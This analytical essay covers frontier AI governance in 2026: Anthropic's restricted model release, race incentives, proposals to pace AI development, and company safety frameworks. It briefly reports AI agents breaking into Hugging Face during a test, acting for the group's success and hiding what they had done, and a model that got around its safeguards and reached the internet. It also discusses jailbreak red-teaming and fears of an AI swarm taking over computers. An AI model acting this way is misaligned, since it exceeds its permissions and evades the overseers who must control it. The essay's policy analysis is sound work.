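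Anthropic had people attack these safeguards before launch. Outsiders working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such techniques. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can spot an attacker before the damage spreads, which is partly why it keeps records of all traffic to these models for 30 days.

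One objection is that Anthropic itself decided when Fable was safe enough to sell. On 2 June it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covers a longer period, noting that the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months.

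Anthropic replies that the safeguards had improved and that it had leaned towards blocking too much. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for the timing (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). A charitable way to reconcile this with Anthropic's statement of 2 June is that giving up precision could have made a quick release possible. The company had stressed that day how hard it was to make safeguards both strong and precise, and a week later it released ones that it admitted were imprecise, which diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. But this would not explain why the company had still described robust safeguards as something for the future.

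Restricting access to frontier models also keeps them from some defenders who need them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Giving defenders early access helps only those chosen to receive it, and nobody can identify every future target in advance. Frustration over the episode led more than 40 companies and other organisations to form an alliance for developing open security tools.

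Anthropic offers the same model in two versions, with the same starting price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the version open to paying subscribers and programmers, where most of the company's apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the terms for the version without some of those limits, which is available only to security teams and life scientists the company has vetted. Apart from an interruption under a US export-control order, Anthropic has kept this arrangement and widened access to the less restricted version. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The arrangement is a real limit on who can do what with a dangerous ability. The checks on it are weaker, since Anthropic chose the tests and decided what counted as passing.

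### The race to the top

Anthropic's hope that rivals will compete on safety depends on incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how these incentives work in recruiting. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

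If the reward is large enough, it reverses the logic of the race. In the two-firm race game, going fast paid each firm one point more than taking care, whatever its rival did. Suppose that customers and recruits now give a careful firm 2 extra points. Firm A's payoff again comes first:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 7, 7 | 2, 6 |
| **A is fast** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

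If B is careful, A gets 7 by taking care and 6 by going fast. If B is fast, A gets 2 by taking care and 1 by going fast. Taking care now gives a firm more points whatever the other does, so both take care, even without an agreement or trust. The reward could be less than 2 points, as long as it is above 1, because a firm would otherwise gain only 1 point by speeding up.

The reward for being careful has to last, though. Suppose a firm earns the 2 points only when it is visibly safer than its rival. Two careful firms then get 5 each, as in the original game, and either can get 6 by speeding up. The stable outcome is one careful firm and one fast firm, with the fast one earning three times as much. Recruits may be an exception, because the fast firm cannot hire a researcher who joins the careful one. If the fast firm loses the 2 points that its careful rival gains, it gets 4, which is less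 than the 5 it would get by matching its rival. Amodei's story about recruits has this form, which makes it a better argument than a general appeal to reputation.

It is unclear how large the reward is. Amodei says the effects are very strong but gives no figures, and there seem to be no independent measurements. Some evidence supports him. Claude's downloads rose after Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, and Axios reports that OpenAI has set up a similar system of restricted access for its own cyber-capable models. But both companies face the same danger from the same kind of model and might have restricted access without any pressure from customers or recruits.

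Other evidence suggests that caution often costs companies more than they earn back from it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That is to its credit, but it would not have been a sacrifice if the market had fully repaid the company. The market may well cover the cost of cheaper practices, such as publishing safety research or running extra tests, but holding back a leading model for months costs far more.

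Amodei seems to accept this about pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls building AI too fast "reckless" and argues that developers could slow down together without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company that slowed down alone would presumably have to sacrifice it. In the terms of the game, he appears to think the reward for going slowly is still below 1.

Amodei acknowledges another difficulty, which lies in the strategy itself. A company can do more to make others improve when it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. He replies that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that Anthropic's record, despite many mistakes, vindicates it. That record is hard to judge from outside, because it has to be compared with an industry in which Anthropic never existed. Amodei added to the doubt when he wrote in September that AI had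 been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, including at Anthropic.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did over decades. Their reasoning does not depend on trusting any developer. They separate the invention of new methods from the making of useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change their habits. A hospital or law firm takes much longer to reorganise around a better model than a laboratory takes to produce one.

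Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers. They see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

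Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late to be useful. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard that caution as a strong natural limit on the speed of adoption.

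"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and much less from development, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than people fear. It also argues that control lies largely with the people and organisations that use AI, who decide what it may do and who answers for it. The paper warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal, and it favours making society more resilient to shocks.

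An incident in 2026 cast doubt on the first of these conclusions. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted the model they ran on. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

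They maintain that other parts of the framework held up. People discovered the misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely even to limited damage. This is roughly what we would expect if danger grows continuously, with small warnings before large ones, and it supports OpenAI's case for learning step by step. But this is only one episode, and people would be slower to notice agents that hid their actions well.

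They agree with security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately against its agents, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the incident. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. These two, among the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, therefore side with the critics on whether OpenAI took due care in this incident, but they do not accept that the industry is heading for disaster.

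The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes the framework more broadly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can make up for a lack of alignment. The events of 2026 give its doubts about slow adoption some support, at least for attacks. Criminals attacking a hospital's computers have no reason to wait for the evidence the hospital would need before trusting a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this exception, treating cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own.

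Their latest restatement came on 10 November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit research group called STABL. They describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In their view, institutions keep society stable but need serious reform. They see alignment as only one defence among many and want resilience, now the most neglected, to become central. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, restricting access, as Anthropic does, can give defenders some time but cannot stop dangerous abilities from spreading for long.

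They now qualify this framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) says it is correct unless there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He argues in a separate online note that even if AI carried out every well-defined task in a job, people would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He considers this human bottleneck a good thing because it gives people places from which to oversee the process. Full recursive self-improvement could remove it, and he thinks regulators should target that directly.

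Amodei says that recursive self-improvement is already starting to happen, but the AI help he describes falls short of the full version that worries Narayanan. Kapoor and colleagues report that when frontier agents were set to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers they produced. People therefore still seem necessary for the hardest part of the work. But Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how fast AI would improve at cybersecurity, and they could be making the same mistake about research.

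## The call to slow down together and the case against it

AI companies and their critics both worry about AI that does AI research, and in 2026 this worry led much of the industry's leadership to ask for a slower pace. Anthropic moved first with its June paper *When AI builds itself*, which raised the possibility of a pause that rival developers would agree on and outsiders could verify. Amodei also wanted the US government to require developers to test advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

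### The employees' letter

In late July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signers make one request, that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

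The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that the companies must coordinate to slow the race if people are to survive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

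### Three steps in September

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalls the night in 2023 when he realised that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He wrote that to anyone who grasps the stakes, "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that only wider action, including international coordination, can make every developer meet formal safety standards. Also on 6 September, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*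 (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. The acceleration he had seen since the summer alarmed him, as did the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Now he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

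His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team continuing, employee-like access, so that it can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
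3. Global coordination. The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

In the November essay, Amodei describes the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that afternoon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening but said the details still needed work. Berkowitz (2026) wondered in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* whether they would agree on what "slow" meant. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also backed Amodei, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented.

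### Five principles in November

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

1. Risk assessment. Developers assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
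3. Embedded evaluators. The law requires the access that Anthropic has already promised, on the model of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
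5. Pacing the frontier. A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

A fixed wait would matter more as research speeds up. Suppose the first generation of models takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With no wait, the total never reaches 360 days, however many generations there are. If every new model must wait 90 days before it can help build its successor, there can be only about four generations a year. A 60-day wait allows about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily allows 26. The rule would therefore slow developers relatively little while models take many months to build, and would constrain them most if AI were doing nearly all the work. Because the rule limits only the number of generations, the fifth principle has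 to deal with large jumps between them.

In September Amodei had suggested pacing the frontier either by capping the computing power used for capabilities research or by setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

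He rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. Parekh notes a large difference between the two plans. Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency to be able to stop training, whereas OpenAI's proposal includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. This difference may help explain why Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found "a chilly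 reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. His rivals agree that the pace is dangerous and were also asking for limits that day, but they have not endorsed his law.

### Why nobody wants to go first

The companies say that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, as in the two-firm race game. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers. A private promise to slow down also does little to reassure competitors who cannot see inside the company. Nolan reports that the developers want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, with someone to verify that a slowdown is happening.

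The labs cannot simply write those rules among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. A pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look very much like such an agreement. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the verified pause Anthropic had raised.

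A good motive may not make such a pact legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court answered that they could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition was harmful. Advocates of joint pacing make a similar argument when they blame competition for the danger.

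A company that decides on its own to slow down doesn't face this antitrust problem, and an agreement on common safety tests is probably less risky than one on release dates. The cleanest solution is a statute, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Critics suspect the developers' motives. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses them of wanting to form a cartel and says, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slows research for safety's sake might also protect its members from cheaper competitors. It applies less to Amodei's legislative principles, under which the companies would not set the pace themselves.

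### Rules that only giants can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. His main argument is that a large developer with a single family of models can spread the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments over billions of dollars in sales, while a business that builds many small, specialised models cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue pays all of it, so a rule that applies equally to both can still force the start-up out of the market.

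The threshold a law sets therefore matters a great deal. In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. It counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern about a fixed threshold has merit, because outside estimates already put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, above it, and the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year.

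Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, and the thresholds in its fifth principle depend on what a model can do. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If those advocates are right, exempting every small developer will leave a gap in the law, and closing it will impose some of the costs Sacks describes.

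Sacks also argues that if the companies think the pace is dangerous, they can slow down today, and this is harder for them to dismiss. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports the challenge under a headline saying that the companies don't need Washington's permission. Sacks wrote that if they failed to act, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By the end of November they had partly met his test. OpenAI had delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and Anthropic had accepted both a delay and a waiting period. The companies gave something up by taking these steps, which makes it less likely that their warnings are merely a lobbying tactic. The steps do not prove that the proposed law is good, because a company can be sincere about a danger and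 still prefer rules that suit it.

Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise them, and Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) reports calls for lawmakers to listen to independent experts. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. These critics could accept most of Amodei's principles if someone else drafted and enforced the law.

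### China

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". The argument has force even if the critics are right about all the dangers, because a slowdown that binds only American companies might leave the most powerful systems with developers beyond the reach of American law, under a government that could use them for repression or war.

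Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in September that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because "(unpaced)" Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. According to Parekh, he puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American developers had to wait 90 days twice in one year, and each wait set them back by the full 90 days, they would lose about six months, the whole lead at the low end of his range. The actual loss should be smaller, since developers could keep using their older models for research, but such a short lead leaves little room for mistakes.

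Amodei has two main answers. The first is that export controls on advanced chips can lengthen the lead, which gives American companies more time to spend on safety. Huang disagrees with him about China, though Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips there. The second is that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model that produced it, and Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its next model's weights. Racing ahead with poor security could therefore help China more than a short wait would. Neither answer deals with a long slowdown, which would require China's cooperation.

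China's response has been limited. Berkowitz found no sign that anyone there was having the same second thoughts as the American executives in September. But Chinese worries about AI are real. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, senior Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for "red lines" that would forbid AI from copying or improving itself without human approval. China's government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. In September 2026, the month of a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of an agreement on pace, but it gives both governments some practice in sharing information about failures, which any agreement would require. This evidence doesn't justify Bessent's certainty that China will never slow down, or any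 plan that relies on China slowing down soon.

### What a delay would cost

Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei makes this point as strongly as opponents of pacing do. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by six months would lead to about 10 million more deaths. That is roughly an eighth of one percent of everyone alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent, as Hubinger does, could easily think the delay worthwhile. Sacks presumably would not, since he says of the fears about AI, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers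 to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic".

The calculation assumes that a six-month delay in frontier development would delay medical benefits in every hospital by six months, which is probably too pessimistic. Trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval also take time, and researchers could go on using existing models during a slowdown. The calculation also assumes that developers would use the extra time well. If they merely trained the same models a little later, the delay would harm patients without making anyone safer.

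### Trump's position

President Trump's tone changed more than his policy did. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By the end of the month the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and on 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. But later in October, Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

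In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He had come to accept that AI needed some management but still opposed the kind of binding law that Amodei wants. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

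### "I will if you will"

Critics who want a slowdown complain that the companies have promised very little. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on OpenAI's essay of the same name, calls the essay's two principles a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. But a developer can always believe that it has not reached that point. Pachocki's promise, which Mowshowitz paraphrases as holding back "as needed", has the same weakness. Amodei says in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test for when the promise would apply.

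VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some employees want to stop training new ones. Both companies are still training models, so either these employees are wrong or the bar for a full stop is higher than the people closest to the models would set it.

A conditional promise can still be worth having when each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. It works best when everyone can see whether the condition has been met. The Paris climate agreement, for instance, was to take effect once at least 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined, so governments knew the exact condition when they signed. The AI companies have not published a comparable threshold, either a number of rivals or a level of capability,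 at which they would all slow down.

Their defenders can reply that a number chosen today might be the wrong one, since nobody has a settled measure of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity could help track general capability, and Amodei has welcomed the suggestion. But perplexity would not show whether a model breaks out of its test environment, so a well-behaved model and a dangerous one could fall on the same side of a threshold based on perplexity alone.

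Amodei's proposed wait is more definite than anything in OpenAI's essay, although somebody would still have to decide when a model counts as "significantly more capable". Anthropic's own 14-day version does not depend on its rivals, but Amodei calls it an experiment. The wait he wants the law to impose on Anthropic and its rivals is four to six times as long, which gives some idea of how much competition holds the company back.

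## Whether the companies' safety frameworks bind them

Anthropic's 14-day wait is the latest of many voluntary promises, many of them in the safety frameworks that leading developers have published since 2023. The industry's defenders cite these frameworks as evidence that companies can restrain themselves without a law. That is true only if a framework can stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

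### From a named danger to a decision

A framework consists of if-then rules. If a model gains a dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready before it goes any further. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance from 2023, describes good practice as fixing thresholds beforehand, committing to specific safeguards at each one and being ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. For biological weapons, a company would go through five steps:

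1. Name the danger. The company works out how its model could help someone kill many people with a pathogen.
2. Set a capability threshold. It describes the ability that would make the danger serious, such as guiding a person with an ordinary science degree through making and releasing a known pathogen.
3. Test for it. Staff and outside experts question the model about virology and laboratory work, or compare how far novices get with the model and without it.
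4. Apply safeguards. The company might add classifiers that block dangerous answers and protect the model's weights against theft.
5. Decide. Somebody judges whether the safeguards are good enough, then releases the model, delays it or stops work on it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends pairing a numerical threshold for danger with one for safeguards. As a hypothetical example, if novices complete 20 percent more of a laboratory procedure with the model than without it, the classifiers must block 99.9 percent of dangerous requests. The company would derive both numbers from a stated limit on the risk it accepts, so that outsiders could see if it later relaxed the limit. All 12 frameworks in the study scored below 25 percent on defining such a limit. A company can go through all five steps and still do as it likes if it words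 the threshold vaguely, or if the people who want to sell the model also judge the result.

### Biological weapons at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Anthropic already applies its safeguards for this level (ASL-3), including classifiers and rewards for outsiders who find ways past them. A model crosses the upper threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

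At the upper threshold, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on detecting such attacks early. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security that would keep even well-funded attackers from stealing a model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic set the upper threshold at substantial help to a state's weapons programme and expected to meet a tougher standard there itself, ASL-4, for both deployment and security. Its firm plan for that threshold now resembles what it already does, though nobody can say exactly how much it gave up, because it never specified what ASL-4 would contain.

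Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve the assessment. A second check is sensible here because a company in a race can easily convince itself that its own model adds little to the danger.

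The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses levels called High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, while a Critical one could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice and, in effect, decide what counts as "sufficiently" minimized.

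The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. A model reaches the first biological level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to severely increase the expected harm. The company then prepares a safety case, and an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

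| | Who decides | Who can overrule them | If biological safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust has a veto if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Promises to keep its existing protections, but not to wait for stronger ones |
| **OpenAI** | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, which has a committee overseeing safety | No release at High; safeguards also needed during development at Critical |
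| **Google DeepMind** | An internal governance body | Unclear | No release until that body accepts the safety case |

These people have to rely heavily on judgement because the tests seldom give a clear answer. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a model was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but its results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

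Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Because of this rule, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without proof that any model had reached the threshold. This is some of the best evidence that a framework can change what a developer does.

In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the classifiers, so a few employees able to steal the weights made little difference. That reasoning may well be right, but because Anthropic changed the standard in the month it first had to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making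 the standard easier to meet.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, contained the industry's best-known pause commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its safety procedures.

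On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from the stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry needs. Of the stricter ones, Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
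- All competitors with comparable models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will wait until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. In game-theory models of the race, a company is most tempted to cut corners in that situation, and Anthropic considers careless rivals likely enough to plan for. Anthropic would still have to publish its reasoning, and it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it would be free to continue.

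Both promises also apply only to models that Anthropic classes as "highly capable", meaning those that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Neither would cover a model that could help create a new pandemic but could not automate AI research.

A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding test because progress compounds. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods, a year's progress is a factor of 9, and two years' progress in one is a factor of 81. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to a doubling, but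 its range extended from well below the threshold to well above it. In July Anthropic had also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI assistance merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Its reason, that such a trend need not lead to acceleration, was coherent, but the change made the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for abandoning the older commitment: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act; American politics had turned against regulation, so governments had not stepped in as models approached the thresholds; and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels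 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also argues that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

Ambiguous tests are a weak reason for dropping the pause. The 2025 policy already had a rule for them, and Anthropic had followed it at what it calls a reasonable cost. The argument about impossible safeguards is stronger, because a promise a company cannot keep will probably fail just when people are relying on it. But the original commitment was made for exactly this case, when a company can build a model but cannot yet make it safe. So the change depends mainly on Anthropic's belief that the world would be no safer if it alone paused. If that belief is right, the new policy is more honest than the old one, but either way it no longer ensures that Anthropic will pause.

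The old promise was also conditional. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

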